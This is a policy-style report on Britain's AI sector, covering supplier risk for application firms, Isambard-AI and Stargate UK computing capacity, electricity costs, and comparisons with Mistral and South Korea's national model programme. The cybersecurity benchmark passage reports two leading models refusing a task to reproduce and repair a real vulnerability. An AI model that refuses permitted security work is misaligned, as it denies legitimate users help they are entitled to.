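The study's revenue figures are inconsistent. An average of £33.9 million for 33 financial services firms implies a total of £1.1 billion, yet the study gives £284.7 million as the lifetime revenue of all the companies in the sample. It also gives companies with 20 to 200 employees an average revenue of £13,500, which is less than one employee's salary. The most likely explanation is a mix-up of units. The abstract published in August 2026 still ranks financial services first but omits the £33.9 million figure.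 The location data do not depend on revenue, so the 41.3% is more reliable than these figures.

Growth in the number of companies was already slowing before 2024. New registrations fell from 425 in 2022 to 219 in 2024, while closures rose from 50 to 101. The data may be missing some recent start-ups that had not yet been identified, but the rise in closures is harder to explain that way.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

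The profit margin of a company that rents a model depends on the supplier's price. Suppose an application firm charges 10 cents for a minute of conversation and pays 2 cents for the language model and 3 cents for everything else. It keeps half of its revenue. That share falls to 30% if the supplier doubles its price and rises to nearly 70% if the model becomes almost free.

Bessemer Venture Partners, an American investor, reported in *The State of AI 2025* that the fastest-growing AI start-ups had gross margins of about 25%, while a steadier group had about 60%. Established software companies usually have margins of 70% to 80%. Many of the fastest-growing firms may have been selling below a sustainable price to win customers, which works only if their costs fall or they can later charge more.

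Suppliers can also withdraw access. Anthropic did this in June 2025 to Windsurf, an American maker of programming tools, cutting most of the company's direct access to Claude models after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Windsurf had little warning and had to find capacity elsewhere, and a British firm would have had no better protection.

A model supplier can also start competing with its customers. In 2023 Jasper, an American company that used OpenAI's models to write marketing text, cut jobs and lowered its own valuation after ChatGPT began offering much the same service. In February 2026 Anthropic released an add-on for legal work, and shares in the British information companies RELX and London Stock Exchange Group fell by about 14% and 13% in a day. The falls reflected investors' fears and are not evidence that either company had lost sales.

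Google's parent company invests in Synthesia through GV, and Google supplies it with video clips. Google also competes with Synthesia, because its office software includes a video tool with talking avatars. Wayve trains its own models but faces a similar conflict, since Nvidia invests in it and also sells driving software that Mercedes-Benz already uses. Wayve has some protection because its software can also run on other companies' chips.

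Application firms can reasonably reply that models are becoming cheaper and easier to replace. The price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 fell by more than 99% in two years. Language models take in text and return text, so switching suppliers is far easier than moving from Nvidia's chips to Graphcore's was. ElevenLabs offers its customers several language models and can switch to another automatically when one fails. Staniszewski told Sequoia that this was partly a precaution in case a supplier became a closer competitor and stopped serving ElevenLabs.

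But falling prices help the firm's rivals just as much. If every company can rent the same model for less, competition will force them to pass most of the saving on to customers. A firm keeps the gain only if it has something that others can't easily rent, such as better data, a trusted brand or connections to a customer's own systems. ElevenLabs, which now gets 55% of its revenue from businesses, connects its agents to telephone networks, customer records and company documents. Staniszewski said these connections take the most time in large organisations.

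So far, the sales figures support this reply. OpenAI and Google sell speech models, but ElevenLabs' recurring revenue roughly doubled in the first eleven months of 2026. Synthesia's revenue almost doubled in 2025 despite competition from Google. Neither result shows how fast the firms would have grown if their suppliers had not competed with them.

Other application firms may be a greater threat to Synthesia. It had annual revenue of about $140 million in January 2026. Its American rival HeyGen passed $200 million in June, having doubled its revenue in eight months, according to the company's press release, *HeyGen verdoppelt seinen Annual Recurring Revenue innerhalb von acht Monaten* (2026). Higgsfield, which offers other developers' video models alongside its own tools, increased its annualized revenue from $20 million to $700 million in a year, according to *Higgsfield Series B* (Dina,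 2026). Higgsfield keeps only part of that revenue because it has to pay those developers. Still, customers evidently do not insist that a video company train its own models.

The greatest technical risk for ElevenLabs is a single model that takes in speech and replies in speech without converting the conversation to text. Such a model replies faster than three separate models that transcribe the speech, write a reply and read it aloud. Staniszewski said in 2026 that businesses still prefer the three-step design because it is more reliable and lets them check each step. A combined model would need tens or hundreds of billions of parameters because it also has to do the language model's work. If customers came to prefer it, companies that already train large language models would have a head start, and ElevenLabs could no longer compete by training only the small speech models.

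## Isambard-AI and Stargate UK: computing capacity and the price of electricity

Training a large language model takes far more computing power than ElevenLabs needs for speech. Britain's most powerful public machine for this is Isambard-AI, on the edge of Bristol. A larger private project, Stargate UK, has been on hold since April 2026, and OpenAI gave regulation and the cost of energy as its reasons.

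### Isambard-AI: chips, cost and users

In the summer of 2023 the government asked supercomputer operators whether any of them could host a large AI machine within a year. According to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the University of Bristol offered to install 3,000 chips, and the government asked for as many as the site's 5-megawatt power supply could run, which turned out to be 5,448. Each chip is an Nvidia GH200, which joins an H100 to an Arm-based processor, so the machine is roughly equivalent to 5,448 H100s.

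Isambard-AI stands in the car park of a science park, where planning applications take eight weeks, compared with at least six months in central Bristol. It arrived in prefabricated modules and opened fully in July 2025, just under two years after the government first called the university. It cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. Five or six years of running costs, mostly for electricity, bring the total to over £300 million.

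The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI was eleventh in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, in November 2025. But most AI companies don't enter their machines in the ranking. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 300 times as much computing capacity as Isambard-AI.

Companies and researchers can apply for free time through several routes, which BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, a guide from the centre that runs the machine, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund describe:

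| Route | Chip-hours | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | Small and medium-sized companies |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Projects in priority areas of science |
| Sovereign AI | up to 1 million | Start-ups that the fund selects |

The largest allocations come with conditions. The UK government's *AI open access call* for 2026 offered 8 million chip-hours, equal to two months' use of the whole machine. Its priority areas include fusion, medical research and AI for scientific discovery, so a general-purpose chatbot might not qualify. Free computing can make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs in early research and 45% in later development. The government can also pause a project to free capacity for an urgent national need.

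### What Isambard-AI could train

In a well-run training job, a GH200 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The whole machine can therefore perform

5,448 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP per day

The university advertises 21 exaflops, or 2.1 × 10^19 operations per second, which is almost ten times the rate in this calculation. That figure is a theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers, and it assumes the chips can skip half of the calculations. Developers still do much of their training with 16-bit numbers, and the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

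*Apertus* (2025), from a Swiss public project that used the same type of chip, reports that training a model with 70 billion parameters took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours. That is 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, so the assumption of 4 × 10^14 is somewhat optimistic. The table gives the time Isambard-AI would need at each speed if nobody else used it and nothing broke down.

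| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time at 4 × 10^14 | Time at Apertus's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 18 days | 22 days |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 36 days | 46 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 106 days | 136 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 7.3 years | 9.3 years |

Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that the training run took 246 million H100-hours, which would occupy Isambard-AI for about five years. On any of these figures, Nvidia would have released several newer generations of chips before the run finished.

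A start-up gets only a small part of the machine. The million chip-hours that the Sovereign AI Fund offers come to

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than half the computing time DeepSeek needed for V3. At $2 an hour, a company could rent the same amount for about $2 million. The time is a useful gift to a young firm, enough to train a good speech model or adapt an open-weight language model, but $2 million is a small sum for a company that has raised even one large funding round.

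The company also can't use all of its hours on the final model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the Swiss model's successor, reports that the main training runs used about 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours allocated to the project. The 2 million excludes experiments, evaluation and later stages of training. At that ratio, a firm with a million chip-hours would have about 220,000 for its main run.

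American companies can repeat large training runs much more often. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. That is about 80 times Isambard-AI's rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the power supply of xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, at 300 megawatts in March 2025, sixty times Isambard-AI's limit.

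The government's next machine, due in 2030, will not close this gap. Its £750 million budget is 3.3 times the cost of Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025. If the hardware cost of the leading systems keeps doubling every year, it will grow 32-fold between 2025 and 2030.

### Stargate UK and the Loughton data centre

Private companies promised much more capacity than the state did. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced a partnership with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale to install chips at several sites, including Cobalt Park in North East England. OpenAI said only that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning that it would consider renting them, and that the number might reach 31,000 over time.

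Stargate UK's chips were meant to run OpenAI's existing models, and the announcement did not mention training. OpenAI planned to serve customers who need their computing done in Britain, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. Even if the partners had built the whole project, it would have been used to run American frontier models rather than to develop British ones.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) took "regulation" to mean copyright. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) gave OpenAI's spending restraint before a stock market listing as another reason. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing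 the project (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026).

Energy costs are a weak explanation for OpenAI's decision to pause Stargate UK. British electricity was already very expensive when OpenAI announced the project, although international tensions pushed prices up further in 2026. OpenAI also failed to complete a deal with Nscale in Norway, where power is cheap. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a site with 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there six days after OpenAI paused Stargate UK.

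Microsoft's decisions are better evidence about Britain, because it dealt with the same supplier, Nscale, in several countries. Besides the Norwegian site, it agreed to use a data centre in Texas where Nscale would install around 104,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). Microsoft was also due to be the main customer of Nscale's £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, a separate project from Stargate UK.

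The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reported that Loughton had planning permission and an agreement for a 90-megawatt grid connection, but that the National Grid could not connect it in time. Nscale had already moved the opening from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* reported that the wait could last several more years. Microsoft pulled out in October. Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* says Nscale is looking for other ways to keep the project going.

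| Project | Planned chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | In use since 2025 |
| Stargate UK, several sites | 8,000, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused in April 2026, no restart reported |
| Nscale, Loughton | 23,040 | Waiting for power, main customer gone |

Nscale's British plans totalled 58,640 chips, according to Tomás in *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners*. If that total includes all 31,000 chips for Stargate UK, the two stalled projects account for 92% of it.

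Loughton would have been large enough for serious training. Its Nvidia GB300 chips do 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as H100s, so the site would have had the equivalent of about 58,000 H100s, over ten times as many as Isambard-AI. By the same method, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken a little over eight months. But Nscale intended the site for Microsoft's cloud service, so a British developer would have had to outbid Microsoft's other customers for most of its capacity.

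### What British industry pays for electricity

In 2024 British industry paid higher electricity prices than industry in any other International Energy Agency (IEA) member with available data, according to Full Fact's *Does the UK have the ‘most expensive’ electricity in the world?* (2025). The IEA's 32 members are mostly rich countries, so the comparison leaves out much of the world, including China.

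The Next Web put Britain's industrial electricity price at more than four times that in the United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity* found the same ratio to American prices in 2023, and a premium of around 50% over France and Germany. The gap with France has probably widened. The *Electricity Tracker* from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, puts it at 81%, although part of its 2025 data is estimated from producer prices.

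The comparison with America needs care because the revised official table has had no American industrial price since 2021, according to Turver's energy blog post *UK Industrial Electricity Prices Still Highest*. Figures from two other sources give a similar ratio. Turver's *High UK Electricity Prices Continue into 2025* reports that large industrial users in Britain paid 25.33p per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in the first half of 2025, compared with a median of 11.25p in 14 EU countries. In *Prices*, the IEA expected energy-intensive industries in the EU to pay about twice the American price that year. Multiplying the two ratios gives a British price about 4.5 times the American one, though the groups of customers are not identical.

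### Electricity's share of the cost of training

Clegg told City AM that energy was "too expensive" in Britain for developers to train large language models there. Epoch AI estimates that training one large model, Grok 4, cost $490 million and took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling and equipment other than the chips. At the 8 to 20 cents per kWh that Epoch AI assumes, electricity made up 5% to 13% of the cost. Nearly all the rest was for chips and other equipment.

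The next table shows what electricity for the same run would cost at different countries' prices, converted at $1.30 to the pound. The French and American figures are rough because they come from dividing the British price by the ratios above.

| Location | Price per kWh | Electricity per chip-hour | Electricity for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Norway, Sweden, Finland | about 8¢ | 10¢ | $25 million |
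| Median of 14 EU countries | 15¢ | 18¢ | $45 million |
| France | 18¢ | 23¢ | $56 million |
| Britain | 33¢ | 42¢ | $102 million |

Training Grok 4 in Britain would have cost about $77 million more than in the United States, a difference equal to 16% of the total cost. The difference with France is about 9%. More efficient equipment narrows the gap. Isambard-AI draws at most 5 megawatts for 5,448 chips, or 0.92 kWh per chip-hour, and at that rate training in Britain would cost about 11% more than in the United States.

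Isambard-AI's budget fits these estimates. If it used its full 5 megawatts all year and paid the average price for large users, its electricity would cost £11 million a year. Over five or six years that would come to £55 million to £67 million, around a fifth of the £300 million total budget.

With this difference in price, electricity for a data centre that used one gigawatt all year would cost about $2.2 billion more in Britain than in the United States. An American company with no particular need to be in Britain has good reason to build in Texas or Norway instead, so Clegg is right about where the largest training sites are likely to go.

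High electricity prices explain much less about why Britain has few developers of its own. Stability AI expected to spend $99 million on computing power in 2023. A 16% surcharge would have added $16 million to a loss it already could not afford, but the company avoided the surcharge by training abroad. A developer that could pay for frontier training in Virginia could probably also pay for it in Britain, despite the higher price.

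### Grid queues, planning and AI Growth Zones

A company that needs a large grid connection in Britain may wait years for it. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) calls slow connections the "single biggest blocker" for these zones, where the government offers data centres faster planning decisions, priority for power and cheaper electricity. Part of the problem is that developers reserve capacity for speculative projects they may never build.

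The government wants to remove these projects from the queue and give their capacity to others it considers important, including those in Growth Zones. It also plans to reserve capacity at particular points on the network and is exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines. It says that together, these measures could shorten the wait for power by up to five years.

Planning is a smaller obstacle in these cases, since Isambard-AI's site had an eight-week process and Loughton had planning permission. It can still delay other projects. Very large developments that need national consent should get a decision in about 18 months but often wait longer, and the government is considering a 12-month target. It is also paying £4.5 million for a team of specialists to help local authorities, which often lack the expertise to assess a data centre.

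The electricity discounts in the Growth Zones are small compared with the gap between the British price and the EU median. From April 2027, subject to legislation, data centres could save up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The government can offer these discounts because these areas sometimes have more wind power than the network can carry south, and balancing the system when that happens costs money. The Scottish discount equals 2.4p per kWh, about a sixth of the price gap, and the North East's is a tenth. On a chip that rents for $2 an hour, the Scottish discount would save about 4 cents.

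Faster grid connections would help more than cheaper electricity, because a developer can budget for high prices but can't train models at a site without power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, by the time a data centre opens three years late, frontier training runs will be about 125 times as large as those it was designed for.

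Some companies avoid the grid. xAI appears to have run Colossus mainly on mobile gas turbines while it trained Grok 4. Nscale has also been looking for its own electricity supply for Loughton, but a private power plant needs its own fuel, equipment and permits.

### Does training have to take place in Britain?

Clegg's claim that no one trains a foundation model in Britain is untrue. Isambard-AI's users are training language models that include Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish. Hazell, a manager at the supercomputing centre, reports in *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) that the start-up Prima Mente is using Isambard-AI to build biological foundation models. Cosine, a British software company, plans to train a coding model on it. None of these is a frontier model in the sense used here, so Clegg's claim is close to the truth if it refers only to the most capable systems.

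A British developer can train models abroad, however, as Stability AI did. OpenAI also treated the location of its staff and its chips separately when it paused Stargate UK but still planned to expand its London office (Quartz, 2026). Nscale, a British company, planned more than four times as many chips for its Texas site as for Loughton.

At $2 per chip-hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost any developer, British or foreign, $490 million. The Sovereign AI Fund's entire £500 million (about $650 million) would pay for one such run and leave little for the experiments before it. A new data centre in Britain would not lower the price much, because its owner would charge market rates to recover the cost of the chips.

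Supporters of domestic capacity reply that cloud companies can favour large buyers with long contracts when chips are scarce, whereas a public machine can put start-ups first. The University of Bristol argues that many companies cannot compete without this help, and that start-ups often go abroad to grow. This is a reason to pay for start-ups' computing time, but for ordinary work the government could do that with vouchers for any cloud service. A national machine has an advantage over vouchers when the data is too sensitive to leave the country or the start-up needs help from the centre's engineers.

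The other main reason to have chips at home is control, since a foreign government has much less power over a machine that the British state already owns. Isambard-AI uses American chips, and Britain may need American permission to import more for its next machine, but a refusal would not shut down Isambard-AI.

The government accepts in its Growth Zones paper that "certain AI workloads can and will be serviced offshore", while Britain keeps the ability to act independently where it matters most. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reports that ministers had already acknowledged Britain was unlikely to become a leading location for the largest training sites.

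A model can also be trained in one country and run in another. A British company could train in Texas, copy the finished weights to a server in Bristol and answer its customers' requests from there. If the American government cut it off during training, it would lose access to the unfinished model unless it had kept copies in Britain. Once it had the finished weights, it would need enough chips in Britain to serve its customers. If the model had few users, that would be far fewer chips than it needed for training.

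## France and South Korea: two mid-sized countries that built their own model developers

France's economy is slightly smaller than Britain's, and South Korea's is about half the size of Britain's. Yet both countries have domestic companies that train large general-purpose language models from scratch. Mistral, in Paris, is the best known, and South Korea has LG AI Research and several competitors. None had reached the frontier by late 2026, but no British-owned company had released a comparable model.

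### How Mistral began

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind's Paris office and was a main author of its Chinchilla study of training compute. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory, where they had worked on the first Llama model. Few people had more relevant experience, and all three were French and already lived in Paris.

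In June, about four weeks after starting work, they raised €105 million before they had a product. The American firm Lightspeed led the round. Other investors included Bpifrance, the French state investment bank; Xavier Niel, a telecoms billionaire; and Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping company CMA CGM.

Stability AI had raised almost the same amount in London eight months earlier, and Lightspeed was one of its lead investors too. American investors were therefore as willing at that time to back a model developer in London as in Paris. Stability divided its money among many projects, whereas Mistral started with one small language model, Mistral 7B, released in September 2023. This 7-billion-parameter model beat a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on every test that Mistral reported. Mistral got its computing power from CoreWeave, an American cloud provider, and Leonardo, a public supercomputer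 in Italy.

### Later investors, customers and data centres

| Date | Raised | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed, United States | about €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz, United States | about $2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst, United States | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML, Netherlands | €11.7 billion |
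| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics, South Korea | over €21 billion |

American venture capital firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and industrial companies led the next two. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company and also uses its models. Public money became important only in 2026, when the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the Samsung round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, also lists the state of Luxembourg and a fund from Phoenix Court, the London group behind the venture firm LocalGlobe, as investors, so some British venture capital has gone into a foundation-model developer in Paris.

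The five rounds come to about €5.8 billion. Anthropic had raised about twenty times as much by October 2026.

Mistral's annualised revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, up from about $20 million a year before, and Mensch expected more than €1 billion for the year. ElevenLabs had about the same annualised revenue. Mistral sells access to its models, as OpenAI does, but it also installs them on customers' own servers and sends engineers to adapt them. Its main selling point is control, and it has pitched its latest model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The company counts more than 125 large businesses as customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. HSBC is based in London but had no British developer to choose.

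Mistral rented its computing power at first and began building its own capacity in 2025. That June it announced a data centre south of Paris for 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and in February 2026 it said it would invest €1.2 billion in another data centre, in Sweden. It is also a partner with Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, in a much larger campus planned near Paris. The campus could eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts, 280 times Isambard-AI's limit.

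The French state helped Mistral as a customer and promoter. The armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement that lets all its services use Mistral's models, and the public employment agency also works with the company. In February 2025, President Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The campus near Paris grew out of an agreement between Macron and the president of the United Arab Emirates. Mistral had also lobbied against binding European rules for foundation models, and in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing them. Apart from Bpifrance's small share of the first round, nearly all of this help came after Mistral had released a good model.

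### Mistral Large 4 against the frontier

Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the weights later that month. The model is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took about two months, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026).

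These figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, and each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is

3,800 × 2.5 × 4 × 10^14 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Mistral's training run used about as much compute as GPT-4 needed in 2023 and a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour, it would have cost about $27 million. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer could have done it in three and a half months. A British company could therefore have found the hardware and afforded this one run, although Mistral's researchers, experiments and earlier models cost far more.

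Independent tests put Mistral's Large 4 well behind the frontier, although the company had announced "frontier performance". The table shows scores on the index that Artificial Analysis rebuilt in October 2026.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | Anthropic, United States | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, United States | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 |
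| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, United States | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | 5 |

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, but it still beat Mistral's largest model by ten points. Mistral's Large 4 was, however, far better than its Medium 3.5. The Mistral scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, the Gemini scores from Souissi (2026), *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, and the DeepSeek, Z.ai and Haiku scores from 杨.

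On the older index, Mistral's preview scored 38, one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Downing (2026) in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. On the new index, it trailed DeepSeek by six points. Chinese models had lost ground to American ones in the same revision, which suggests that followers do better on familiar public tests than on new ones.

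Mistral's Large 4 did best in cybersecurity. In one test, which requires a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, regards the result as partly a measure of refusal policy. Maier calls Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China, though behind the leading Chinese ones. A company that needs a model for its own servers may reasonably choose Large 4, especially if the company does not want a Chinese model. By the definition used here, though, Mistral develops foundation models but is not a frontier developer.

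France also had no more notable models than Britain in 2025, when Stanford HAI counted only two in the whole of Europe.

### LG AI Research and South Korea's five notable models

LG AI Research made four of South Korea's five notable models of 2025. LG, a group that makes electronics, chemicals and batteries and owns a mobile network, set up the laboratory in December 2020 with money from its member companies. It hired Honglak Lee, a machine-learning professor at the University of Michigan who had worked at Google, as its chief AI scientist. The laboratory released its first large model, EXAONE, a year after it was founded, before ChatGPT came out.

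The models behind this count were good for their size, but fairly small. EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, has 32 billion parameters and trained on 14 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 14 × 10^12 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

or slightly less than DeepSeek's V3 and under 1% of Grok 4. LG could therefore lead the world outside America and China in notable models without training anything close to the largest systems. It began to train much larger models when the government launched a national contest.

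### The contest for a national foundation model

The contest began in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the goal as a home-grown model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. That August, the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the games company NC's AI business, and the start-up Upstage. They would get free use of Nvidia chips, and the weakest would be eliminated at each stage.

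The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed two teams. NC's team had low scores. The ministry decided that the model from Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, was not independent enough because it used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Motif Technologies, a small start-up, won an extra selection round held to fill the gap.

For the second evaluation, in August, the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert opinion and 25 to user tests. The Artificial Analysis scores come from an earlier version of the index, so they are not comparable with Mistral's.

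| Team | Model | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry eliminated the team whose model had the highest index score. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world at the time, yet the ministry judged it less usable than the others, as Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported. The scoring rules explain how this could happen. The index was worth 25 of the 100 points, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, a Korean report of the ministry's briefing. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's lead over LG was worth

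(47 − 31) × 25/100 = 4 points

The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user tests and 2.4 in the expert assessments, which was enough to cancel that lead. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but by October only the other three teams were still in the contest.

The ministry's choice was defensible, because it wanted models that industry and public bodies would use, and a high benchmark score does not guarantee that. Some people also suspected that contestants had tuned their models to the tests, although Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation. But the contest was meant to close the gap with the world's best models, and the ministry dropped the model that had come closest to them.

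Each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first. The ministry values each team's allocation at 40 billion won, or roughly $30 million. A thousand B200s have less than half the computing power of Isambard-AI. The subsidy is generous for a start-up like Upstage but small for LG or SK.

### A second project with more money

Officials soon concluded that the contest was too small. Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 had convinced both the government and the companies that competition had entered a new phase. On the October index, 95% of the leading score was about 55. According to the results Artificial Analysis published, only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level.

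In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. It will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data, according to Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The state will take shares in return, and companies must match its investment. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, reports that ministers plan to invite applications once parliament passes the 2027 budget and choose the recipients around February.

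The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said it would be unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. In an interview published as *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026), he instead set the target near the best Chinese models and said that 1,000 chips per team would not be enough to reach it. His caution is justified, since Anthropic spent $3.5 billion on computing and infrastructure in about 32 days in the third quarter of 2026.

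The contest will continue alongside the frontier project, with two winners due in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who doubts that anyone would use the contest's models once a better Korean one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." Rising fixed costs are again the problem, since a target set in 2025 was out of date before the contest could choose its winners.

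### What industrial groups and internet companies supply

LG and SK can pay for research from the profits of other businesses, as Alibaba and ByteDance do in China. They can also test models in their own factories, shops and call centres, so their laboratories' first customers are companies in the same group. SK Telecom is South Korea's largest mobile operator, and the ministry praised it for using its model commercially on a large scale. Its sister company SK hynix is a leading maker of the memory that Nvidia's chips need.

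South Korea's internet companies supply its model developers with users, text and engineers. Naver built a search engine that Google never displaced, and in 2021 it announced HyperCLOVA, a language model with 204 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. Sung Kim, who had run Naver's AI laboratory, founded Upstage in 2020. Upstage now plans to reach the public through Daum, another Korean web portal, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026). A researcher in Seoul can therefore learn to build large models at a Korean company and then start another, whereas in London the equivalent employer has usually been American.

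Language also helped South Korean developers. Naver said it trained HyperCLOVA on 6,500 times as much Korean text as was used for GPT-3. Early American models were weak in Korean, so a local developer had something to sell even if its model was worse overall. English-speaking customers in Britain got the full benefit of American models from the start.

Britain's large companies have mostly bought AI from others. Vodafone signed a ten-year partnership with Microsoft in January 2024 that included the use of OpenAI's models. British banks and drug companies could afford to back a developer as LG did, but none has done so on a similar scale, perhaps because their shareholders expect them to stick to their main business. A family-controlled Korean group finds it easier to pay for a laboratory that may lose money for years. Even SK Telecom did not rely entirely on its own models, and invested $100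 million in Anthropic in 2023.

### Aleph Alpha: industrial backing without a frontier developer

Germany tried something similar with Aleph Alpha. Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, co-founded the Heidelberg company in 2019. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding from German companies including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The economy minister welcomed the deal as good for European sovereignty, and the company's early customers included public bodies.

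But only about €110 million of the money was ordinary equity, and much of the rest was research funding and promised purchases. Aleph Alpha raised about as much share capital in that round as Mistral did in its first. But its models fell behind, and in 2024 it switched from competing in language models to making software that helps governments and companies use them. Andrulis said that a European language model alone was not a sufficient business.

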